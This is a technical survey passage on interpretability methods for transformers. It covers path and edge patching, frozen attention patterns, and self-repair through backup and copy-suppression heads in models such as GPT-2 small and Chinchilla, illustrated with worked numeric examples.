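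A separate test checked what the Name Movers would output if they attended perfectly to a name. It multiplied the residual stream at each name after the first MLP by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For all three Name Movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Because the test bypasses the attention pattern, it shows that these heads copy names but not how they come to attend to the right one.

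To find which heads affect where the Name Movers attend, Wang and colleagues used the Name Movers' queries as the receiver. They left out the values because the Name Movers seemed to just copy tokens, and the keys because the right name comes early in the sentence, where its key can hold little information about the task. The heads that stood out were 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching all four at once made the Name Movers attend less to the right name and more to the first mention of the other name.

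None of these four heads had a large effect in the logit experiment. Both results are correct, because queries can change a head's output only through its attention weights. If the experimenter freezes the Name Movers' attention patterns, the path into their queries has exactly zero effect, however much the queries change. The S-Inhibition Heads can still affect the logits directly and through whatever later heads read from the final token. A frozen-pattern experiment would therefore rank the S-Inhibition Heads far below the Name Movers, although the Name Movers cannot select between the names without them.

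The S-Inhibition Heads send two kinds of information, which Wang and colleagues separated with altered source sentences. A position signal marks where the repeated name first occurred, and a token signal identifies the name. They patched the four heads' outputs with each signal kept, reversed or, for the token signal, randomised, and recomputed everything downstream. The resulting logit difference was close to

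$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal. The mean error was 7% of the unmodified logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as identity. The two signals together also accounted for the whole average gap between the Name Movers' attention to the right name and to the wrong one.

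Wang and colleagues then went one step further back, making the S-Inhibition Heads' values the receiver, and found four heads that matter, all active at the second mention of the repeated name. Two are Duplicate Token Heads (0.1 and 3.0) and two are Induction Heads. The altered content then enters the Name Movers' queries, and pass 4 recomputes their patterns, so freezing patterns throughout the model would remove most of this effect.

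The Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11) act through an even longer path. They affect the keys of the Induction Heads, so their influence depends on changed attention at both the Induction Heads and the Name Movers. The effects measured at queries, keys and values also include any compensation by later heads, such as the backup name movers.

### Separate paths into queries, keys and values

A source activation can affect a later head through its queries, keys or values, and an experimenter can patch each route separately. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers several times, shows why the choice of patch matters. Suppose run 1 starts at C and its prompt contains the record C→D, so its answer is D. Run 2 starts at A and its prompt contains A→B and C→E, so its answer is B. Copying a head's attention pattern from run 1 into run 2 should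 make the head look up C in run 2's records and answer E, whereas copying the head's whole output should produce D. In the study, the two patches did produce different answers, because the pattern patch transfers only where the head reads.

The routes are harder to separate in models where heads share keys. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* patches queries, keys and values one head at a time across 1,152 heads, in a model where each group of four heads shares the same keys. Overwriting a key would affect all four heads, so the key patch leaves the shared keys alone and recomputes only one head's attention scores using the source run's keys. The value patch keeps the base run's attention weights and changes only the content they multiply.

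Effects through different routes can also have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues found that the Duplicate Token Heads supported the right answer through the S-Inhibition Heads' values but appeared to work against it through their keys. Ordinary patching of a Duplicate Token Head would show only the net effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make these routes part of the definition of path patching. Instead of freezing heads in one pass and releasing them in another, they rewrite the model's computation so that every consumer of an activation has its own copy of everything upstream. For a network with two layer functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ and residual connections, the rewritten form is

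$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting all four inputs to the same $x$ gives the original network. Each copy of the input corresponds to exactly one path, so an experimenter can feed a counterfactual input into $x_3$ alone. This changes what $f_1$ receives from $f_0$ but not what $f_0$ sends directly to the output, so $f_0$ in effect has two values at once.

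Path patching gives a head's queries, keys and values each their own copy of the upstream computation, so attention patterns don't need to be frozen separately. A head's pattern changes only if a path into its queries or keys carries the counterfactual input. Freezing patterns is therefore equivalent to giving the base input to every path that enters a later head through its queries or keys, while paths through values can carry the counterfactual input.

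Wang and colleagues change the path they suspect matters and look for a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead hypothesise which paths matter, feed counterfactual text into all the others, and check that the output hardly changes. They score a hypothesis by the share of the model's behaviour it explains, which is 100% if the replacement leaves every result unchanged and 0% if it does as much damage as replacing all the paths under study.

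They applied this to the induction heads of an attention-only model with two layers, measuring the change in loss on each token of ordinary web text. An induction head should find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. The simplest account has the queries read only the current token, the values read only the token to be copied, and the keys read only the output of a head that attends to the previous token. They tested each part of this account alone, then all three together. After that they allowed each input some extra local paths through the first layer:

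| Input of the induction heads | Explained by the simplest account | Explained with extra local paths |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64% | 86% |
| Queries | 49% | 73% |
| Keys | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

Replacing only the paths into the values leaves an induction head's attention pattern unchanged, and information from the copied token's own position then explains 86% of the behaviour. Where the heads attend is harder to explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raised the overall score to 55% by letting the queries and keys draw on the last few tokens. One of the heads also attends to earlier tokens that tend to repeat, whether or not the preceding text matches. Adding the paths through the keys that account for this raised the score to 73.5%. An analysis that froze the induction heads' patterns would have found a simple copying mechanism and missed most of what these refinements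 uncovered.

### Freezing every pattern to test what a comma holds

Researchers sometimes want to measure the content that a head moves. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model stores the sentiment of a phrase on the comma that follows it. Their prompts for Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, describe one person who hates parties and another who loves them. Each prompt then says that both were invited to a gala and ends with "John feels very", which the model should complete with "excited" or "nervous".

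They copied attention heads' value vectors from a prompt with the opposite preferences and froze all attention patterns. Their reason was that the model could otherwise avoid attending to the altered commas, and the experiment would then understate how much information the commas hold. They found these changes in the logit difference:

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
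| The phrase without the comma | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The comma, which has no emotional meaning, therefore matters about as much as the words before it. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif, in which the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at an intermediate token and reads it from there later. Such tokens mattered more with distance. With no extra text, replacing the values at the full stops that ended the phrases had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens added, the ratio was 1.15.

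The −38% and −37% add up to the −75% for the whole phrase. Freezing the attention patterns makes this more likely, because each head's output is then a sum of its values with fixed weights, so changes at different tokens add up within the head. MLPs and layer normalisation could still have made the effects non-additive. The percentages apply to the attention weights of the original run, so they measure how much sentiment the model takes from the commas with those weights, but they don't show whether the weights would shift after the change.

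Tigges and colleagues also tested the idea on real film reviews, and they do not describe freezing attention in this test. They removed the component of the residual stream that encodes sentiment, a single direction in their analysis, from every comma. This cut the logit difference by 18% and accuracy by 18 percentage points. Removing it from every token cut them by 71% and 38 points. The commas therefore account for nearly half of the accuracy loss, which Tigges and colleagues stress, but only about a quarter of the loss in logit difference. These results support the motif even when attention can respond, but they suggest a smaller role for commas than the frozen experiment on constructed prompts does.

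### Patching one edge, or one whole path

Wang and colleagues chose their senders and receivers by hand. Automated methods treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes, and score every connection between them. Conmy and colleagues published one such method, ACDC, in 2023. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes ACDC as starting at the logits and working backwards, replacing one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted run and measuring how much the output changes.

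Patching an edge replaces the message from one node to another and recomputes the receiver and everything after it. If the edge enters a head's queries or keys, that head's attention pattern changes, and so do the patterns of all later heads. The main difference from Wang and colleagues' method is that they count a route from sender to receiver through an MLP as part of the direct effect, whereas edge patching treats it as two separate edges.

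Running the model once for each edge is expensive, so edge attribution patching estimates the scores from gradients. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the estimate for an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

$$g(u \to v) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and counterfactual inputs, $M$ is the output measure, and the gradient is with respect to the input of $v$. For an edge into queries or keys, the gradient passes through the softmax. If a head already attends almost entirely to one token, its query and key edges can therefore get scores near zero, a weakness the method shares with attribution patching.

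Haklay and colleagues' method, PEAP, avoids this problem for the receiving head. It scores connections between specific token positions within a head. To do this, it computes the head's new output, keeping the softmax weights when a value vector changes and rerunning the softmax when a key or query changes. It then multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of $M$. PEAP therefore computes the head's own shift in attention exactly and approximates only the response of later components.

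Keeping positions separate also prevents scores from cancelling. An edge can help at one token and hurt at another, and earlier automated methods often summed its scores over all tokens. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by the sum of their scores and by the sum of their absolute scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data.

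Brunello and colleagues object that an edge score covers more than one path. When the receiver's output changes, the change spreads along every route to the logits, so the score of an edge also depends on components that have nothing to do with the path under study. Their method, IPE (Isolating Path Effects), passes on only the change that travels along one complete path. For a path from $a$ through $b$ to $c$, with $x$ for each node's normal input and $f$ for the function it computes, the changes are

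$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \quad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \quad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

where $x'_a$ is the counterfactual input. The method adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and reads off the logits. A head on the path reruns on its altered input, so its pattern can change, while a head off the path contributes exactly what it did before. In the indirect object circuit, the isolated path from an S-Inhibition Head through Name Mover 9.9 to the logits would include 9.9's shift in attention. It would leave out any reaction to 9.9's new output by heads in layers 10 and 11, which path patching into the queries of 9.9 includes.

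Brunello and colleagues tested IPE on the indirect object task, where it recovered 97.5% of the heads in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the counterfactual version scored almost the same as edge patching in GPT-2 small (2.24 against 2.30, where higher is better) but much lower in a Qwen-2.5 model (0.35 against 1.21). Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few paths in the larger model. The benchmark also required edge scores, so they scored each edge by summing the scores of its paths. The comparison therefore tests the search and this conversion as much as the idea of isolating a path.

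These methods differ in which patterns they allow to respond:

| Method | Pattern of the receiving head | Patterns of later heads |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching to the logits (Wang and colleagues) | No head receives the change | Fixed, along with the rest of each head's output |
| Path patching into queries or keys | Recomputed | Recomputed |
| Path patching into values | Base run's weights | Recomputed |
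| Value patching with patterns frozen (Tigges and colleagues) | Base run's weights | Base run's weights |
| Edge patching | Recomputed if the edge enters queries or keys | Recomputed |
| Edge attribution patching | Linear approximation | Linear approximation |
| PEAP (Haklay and colleagues) | Recomputed if a query or key changes | Linear approximation |
| IPE (Brunello and colleagues) | Recomputed | Recomputed only for heads on the path |

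### Why path effects need not add up to the total

Even when the experimenter opens every route one at a time, the separate effects can miss part of the total. Take the small network in which head $h$ adds 2 to a logit directly and 1 through an MLP, and also feeds the later head $g$. Before the ablation, $g$ attends to the name, the first token and the final token with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and its values there are 4, 0 and 5. Let the ablation of $h$ remove the value of 5 and move the weights to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Path patching from $h$ then gives these losses:

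- Path to the logits, including the MLP: 3.
- Path into the values of $g$: 0.2 × 5 = 1.
- Path into the queries of $g$: 3.4 − (0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 5) = 0.6.

These effects sum to 4.6, but ablating $h$ and recomputing everything has an effect of 5.6. The query experiment shifts attention towards a value of 5 that the full ablation removes, so the shift looks less harmful than it is. The missing 1 is the interaction between changed attention weights and changed values, which no single-route experiment includes.

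Queries and keys interact in the same way, because an attention score is their product. Suppose a head attends to a token only when one earlier component marks the query and another marks the key, which is the kind of match induction heads rely on. Removing either mark destroys the match, so each path alone accounts for the whole effect, and the two effects sum to twice the total. If the experimenter instead starts from a run with neither mark and restores one at a time, neither path has any effect.

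Adding up edge scores raises a different problem, because an effect that crosses two edges appears in both scores. Consider again the version of the network in which the ablation moves the weights of $g$ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The edges from $h$ go to the logit (2), the MLP (1), the queries of $g$ (1.6) and the values of $g$ (1), where each number is the drop in the logit when that edge is removed. Removing the edges from the MLP and from $g$ to the logit lowers it by 1 and 3.4 respectively. These scores sum to 10, but the three components contribute only 6.4. The extra 3.6 is the effect of $h$ through the MLP and $g$, which the sum counts twice.

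The induction results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show a gap of this kind in a trained model. Under the simplest account, the paths they replaced left 36% of the behaviour unexplained for values, 51% for queries and 47% for keys. These sum to 134%, but replacing all of those paths together left only 72% unexplained. Part of the gap comes from their measure, which takes the absolute change in loss on each token. Changes in opposite directions can therefore offset each other when the paths are replaced together, but not when the separate results are added.

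Paths can also cancel each other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a layer that learns to erase some information from the residual stream. The path through the layer and the direct path around it each have a large effect, but together they have almost none. With redundancy, individual effects can instead be hidden. If several components compute the same answer and the model follows the majority, changing one path at a time may show nothing, and any majority is sufficient to explain the behaviour. A good score for a set of paths therefore shows that the set is sufficient, but not that it contains everything the model uses.

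The sums are more reliable for small changes. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, when second-order and higher terms are negligible, the effects of patching the orthogonal components of a residual-stream state one at a time sum to the effect of replacing the entire state. Swapping names or reversing a preference is often too large a change for this to hold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead test all the paths they consider unimportant in one run, using the same counterfactual input for each, so paths that cancel still cancel and components that computed the same answer still agree.

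## How much self-repair happens through changed attention?

When an experimenter ablates a component, later components sometimes compensate for part of the lost effect, a behavior called self-repair. If they do so by attending to different tokens, the repair appears when attention patterns are recomputed but not when they are frozen. The clearest case is the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small.

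### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name into the prediction. They mean-ablated all three known Name Movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, or roughly 0.2 out of 3.56.

They then repeated path patching to the logits on the ablated model and found strong direct effects from heads that had not stood out before. They selected the eight strongest and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

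Backup heads also affect circuit tests. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the correct name's logit. The simpler circuit matched the model's normal performance about as well as the full circuit did. It fell far behind the model only when they knocked out the same heads in both, because the model still had heads that could replace the missing ones. Even the full circuit had gaps of this kind. A search for the most damaging sets of heads to knock out found one where the circuit and model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

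Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when a part is missing. They did not settle whether self-repair occurs in other tasks or models.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues answered both questions with DeepMind's 32-layer Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without any form of dropout. Their 1,209 prompts were factual statements missing the final word, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer and each MLP, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction with the total effect of resample-ablating it.

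For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than the total effect of ablating it, although one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except in late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more than it had in the intact run, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew severed heads. Several late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top prediction (which McGrath and colleagues call erasure) lowered it less after the ablation.

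Both responses count as compensation, which the paper defines as the summed change in the direct effects of all later layers:

$$CE = \sum_{\text{later attention}} \Delta DE \;+\; \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta DE$$

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable from the direct effect at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. From layer 14 onwards, the slope of the fit was below one, so compensation was incomplete on average.

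Attention played a smaller role when deeper layers were ablated. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers made up much of the response. By layer 22, MLPs predicted the response better than attention did, and at layer 23 almost the entire response came from weaker erasure by MLPs. The most regular compensation in this model therefore came mostly from MLPs, which have no attention pattern.

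Where attention layers did respond, it was probably because their attention weights changed. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer only at the final token, which leaves the residual stream at earlier tokens unchanged. A later head at the final token could therefore change its output only if its attention weights changed or if it read something new from the final token. The paper does not separate these two possibilities.

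Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still self-repairs, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, so that networks that tolerate such damage do better.

### A measure of repair for single heads

Ablating a whole layer is a large change, and both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on general text. They defined self-repair as

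$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token when everything is recomputed, and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 to the correct token's logit and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

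They applied this to every head of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. Other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, showed the same pattern, mainly in their later layers. The repair was incomplete across general text in every model.

Repair also varied greatly from token to token. A head might look well repaired on average even though some tokens showed almost no repair and others showed so much that the model did better without the head. For head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, direct effect and measured loss had no clear relationship. Rushing and Nanda conclude that rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired" are false, so the Chinchilla average may not hold for individual heads.

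They divide self-repair into three parts, according to what changes its contribution after the ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta DE \;+\; \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta DE \;+\; \Delta DE_{\text{LayerNorm}}$$

The last part is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total. The first part is not the same as repair through changed attention patterns, because a head's direct effect can also change when its values change, and an MLP's can change when an earlier head attends to different tokens. To isolate the repair that comes from changed patterns, an experimenter would run the ablation twice, once with patterns recomputed and once with them frozen, and compare the losses.

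### Repair without attention

Some self-repair cannot involve attention. Rushing and Nanda measured repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. In these models, a layer's attention heads and MLP read the same input, so only the final layer normalisation and the unembedding come after a last-layer head.

Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the scale by which the normalisation divides it falls from $S$ to $S'$, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. For a last-layer head, the logit changes by

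$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change in scale adds 0.2 to the existing logit and increases the amount removed by the ablation to 0.51, so the net change is −0.31. A 2% change in scale has repaired 0.19, more than a third of the head's direct effect.

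The size of this effect depends on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation could raise the correct logit on tokens where the head had contributed positively to it.

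Across models, they estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They rightly treat this figure as a rough indication. It covers only the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most, and they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because uncapped shares produced absurd averages. The 30% is also a share of the direct effect, although they mistakenly describe it as a share of the total repair in their list of findings.

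MLPs provide the other route to self-repair that doesn't involve attention. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the measured repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons help depends on the text. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

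### Copy suppression

Attention heads can release a suppressed prediction in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains how this works for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads in the indirect object circuit, along with head 11.10.

Copy suppression takes three steps. First, earlier layers start to predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they start to predict "love" again. Next, the suppressing head, at the last position, attends to the earlier "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war".

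McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps by examining the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a query consisting only of a token's unembedding vector matches that token's key better than any other key. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. On web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect as measured by the change in the model's output probabilities, but only 45% as measured by the absolute change in loss on each token.

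In the indirect object task, the suppressed prediction is the right answer. The Name Movers predict "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not enough to change the outcome. When the Name Movers are removed, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the two heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less.

To measure how much this contributes, McDougall and colleagues recorded each downstream component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). A component's share of the repair is

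$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Wang and colleagues had credited the recovery to heads that start copying the name, but 39% of it came from the two negative heads, which stopped suppressing the name.

The share of repair that runs through attention is probably well above 39%, because backup heads respond through their attention as well. McDougall and colleagues describe the two groups as opposites:

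| Head type | Attention to a name while Name Movers predict it | Effect on that name's logit | What changes after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | More | Lowers it | They attend less and suppress less |
| Backup heads | Less | Raises it | They attend more and copy more |

Both changes raise the logit difference. These results don't give an exact figure for self-repair through changed attention, because the shares come from changes in direct effects, not from a run with frozen patterns. They also cover only one task in a small model.

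Suppression heads can also compensate for one another. If head 10.7 is missing, the prediction it would have pushed down remains, and head 11.10 suppresses it more strongly. McDougall and colleagues tested this by blocking the influence of 10.7 on later components while keeping its direct effect on the output. Both heads then suppressed the same token, and the loss rose about twice as much as when they left the path from 10.7 to 11.10 open.

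### What sets the queries

The Name Movers write at the final token, where the negative and backup heads form their queries. McDougall and colleagues examined this Q-composition in several ways.

One test used only the model's weights. It applied the product of a Name Mover's OV matrix and a later head's QK matrix to 141 names, to measure whether a name copied by the Name Mover attracts or repels the later head's attention. Copied names attracted the attention of negative heads and repelled that of backup heads, as the table shows.

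In another test, they replaced what the negative heads receive from the Name Movers with activations from sentences about three unrelated names. Normally the negative heads attend more to the right name than to the wrong one. After the replacement, the difference in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Based on this result, they attribute almost all of the 39% to copy suppression.

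The negative heads' attention depends only partly on the prediction itself, that is, the component of the residual stream along the unembedding vector of the right name. McDougall and colleagues split the attention score of head 10.7, a negative head, into terms from each earlier component. The head's preference for the right name came mostly from Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9. For both, the part of the output perpendicular to the unembedding vector contributed slightly more than the part along it.

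The two types of head differed most clearly when the researchers added scaled copies of 9.9's output to the queries. The more they added, the more the negative heads attended to the right name, even when they added only the part along the unembedding vector. Adding only that part did not reduce the backup heads' attention as expected. In a separate experiment, they added the changes caused by the ablation to the later heads' queries, minus the part along the unembedding vector, and most backup heads responded about as strongly as before. The backup heads must therefore respond to some other signal, which the paper does not identify.

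On ordinary text, too, the unembedding direction only partly explains head 10.7's behavior. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the part of each query along the unembedding vectors, the head kept 25% of its effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

Rushing and Nanda offer a broader explanation for the backup heads. On general text, some of these heads act as name movers themselves, so "backup" describes their role only in the indirect object task. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers read, the heads started copying names. Perhaps earlier layers write a signal that a name needs moving, the first suitable head acts on it, and that head's output indicates that the name has been moved. Without that head, the signal remains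 for a later one. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis, and they mention evidence against it, including an anecdotal observation that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have backups.

### Evidence from newer models

The work on GPT-2, Chinchilla and Pythia dates from 2022 to 2024, and its models are small and old by current standards. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that compensation between layers also occurs in more recent open models and that MLPs produce much of it. The study compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to write a vector partly opposed to the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean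 exactly opposite directions.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of a layer's contribution the next layer could read in Llama 3.1 8B. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it entirely, the next layer often wrote a vector that partly reproduced the missing one, most strongly in early layers. They link this to self-repair, but warn that removing a whole layer puts the model in a state it never reaches normally, and that the compensation may be unrelated to the corrections they see in ordinary runs.

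Their results bear only indirectly on attention. The outputs of attention layers tended to agree with one another, while MLP outputs opposed those of the preceding attention layer and MLP. MLPs therefore seem to make most of the corrections. Attention may still help to select them, since the number of corrections per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. The intervention let the whole next layer respond, so it doesn't show how much of the response depended on new attention weights.

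GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. The best-documented attention repair thus comes from a model family that lacks the corrections found in most newer ones, so the 39% may not apply to them. Models can also recover from damage to the input instead of the network. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, treat this as a related but distinct problem. In a small attention-only model, they could ablate all eight heads of a single layer with little loss of accuracy on corrupted number sequences.

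### When repair through attention goes unnoticed

Rushing and Nanda's measure sums all the changes that happen after the ablated head. If some later components repair the loss while others are impaired by it, their effects can cancel. A variant of the small network with heads $h$ and $g$ illustrates this.

The direct path, the MLP and the values of $g$ (4 at the name, 0 at the first token and 5 at the final position) are the same as before, but $h$ now reduces $g$'s attention to the name. In the intact run, $g$ puts weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on these positions. Ablating $h$ changes the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so $g$ behaves like a backup head.

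| Contribution to the logit | Intact run | $h$ ablated, all recomputed | $h$ ablated, patterns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ directly | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $g$, reading from the name | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| $g$, reading from the final position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4.8** | **2.4** | **0.8** |
| **Loss** | | **2.4** | **4** |

The direct effect of $h$ is 2, so the measure gives −2.4 − (−2) = −0.4. When the ablated head had a positive direct effect, Rushing and Nanda classify a negative value as downstream breakage, not repair, and set the case aside. But the shift in the attention of $g$ did restore 1.6, the difference between the two losses. The measure is still negative because the MLP and the values of $g$ lost 2 at the same time.

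Splitting the result by component recovers only part of the repair. The contribution of $g$ rises from 1.8 to 2.4, a repair of 0.6, but this combines a gain of 1.6 from its new weights with a loss of 1 from its values. Only a comparison with a frozen-pattern run separates the two effects. The separation is clean here because $g$ puts a weight of 0.2 on the final position in both runs, so weights and values do not interact.

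The net measure can therefore miss attention repair for heads that also feed later components. It works best for heads such as the Name Movers, which mainly affect the logits directly.

### What freezing the patterns switches off

Freezing patterns removes repair that depends on new attention weights and leaves the other routes open:

| Route of repair | Patterns frozen | Head outputs frozen |
|---|---|---|
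| Backup heads attend more to the right name | Off | Off |
| Negative heads attend less to the right name | Off | Off |
| Later heads move changed values | On | Off |
| MLPs erase less | On | On |
| The final normalisation scale falls | On | On, unless the experimenter fixes it |

The on and off entries describe direct responses to the ablation. An MLP may also respond to what a backup head writes, and that part of its response disappears when the backup head's response does.

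In the indirect object task, freezing patterns should remove almost all repair by attention heads. The Name Movers write only at the final token, so with frozen attention weights, later heads could respond only through the content they read from that token. The gap between the 5% loss and the loss under frozen patterns would then measure how much the model recovers through changes in attention, including the MLP responses to those changes.

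However, the frozen run would not show the Name Movers' normal contribution, because heads 10.7 and 11.10 would keep their old attention weights on "Mary" and continue to push down a prediction that the Name Movers no longer make.

Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and a negative head responds to it by subtracting 1. A backup head adds nothing in the intact run but would add 1.5 if the name mover were missing. MLPs and normalisation play no role. The intact logit difference is then 3 − 1 = 2. Three ways of ablating the name mover give three losses:

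- With all patterns recomputed, the negative head stops subtracting and the backup head adds 1.5. The logit difference falls from 2 to 1.5, a loss of 0.5.
- With all patterns frozen, the negative head still subtracts 1 and the backup head stays idle. The logit difference falls from 2 to −1, a loss of 3.
- With only the backup head's pattern frozen, the negative head stops subtracting and nothing replaces the name mover. The logit difference falls from 2 to 0, a loss of 2.

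In the intact run, the name mover added 3 and caused a subtraction of 1, so its net contribution was 2. The recomputed ablation understates this because it counts a contribution that the backup head did not make in the intact run. The frozen ablation overstates it because it keeps the subtraction after the name mover is removed.

Self-repair is therefore a reason to distrust ablation only when the repairing component was inactive before the ablation, as with backup heads. When the repair comes from heads or neurons that stop suppressing, as in copy suppression and MLP erasure, the smaller effect of the ablation reflects suppression that was already happening in the intact model. The 39% from McDougall and colleagues can thus be read as the part of the repair that does not make the Name Movers look less important than they are.

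A component's role also depends on the question being asked. If a researcher wants to know how the model produces its answer, the work of the Name Movers matters whether or not other heads could replace them. If the researcher wants to remove a behaviour, the 5% loss is the relevant number, because the model will still give the answer without them. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network is responsible, or the circuits that compensate after its removal.

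Ablations also put a model in states that it would not reach on any real text, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that some observed repair is a by-product of this. To limit the problem, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation scale or patching individual paths. They are not very worried about circuit discovery, which only has to decide whether a component matters. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a substantial underestimate rarely changes which ones are selected. Narrow tasks are an exception because repair can be nearly complete. A search that scored heads by the loss from ablating them could rank the three Name Movers low, although they produce most of the answer in the intact model.

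## How much do patching and steering effects shrink when attention is frozen?

Two recent studies each tested an intervention with attention patterns recomputed and with them frozen. One copied activations between runs, and the other tested steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In both, freezing the patterns removed about a tenth of the effect on average. But it removed more than a third of the effect of directions trained to change the output, and it would remove the entire effect of steering methods that edit queries.

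### Whole states and learned directions

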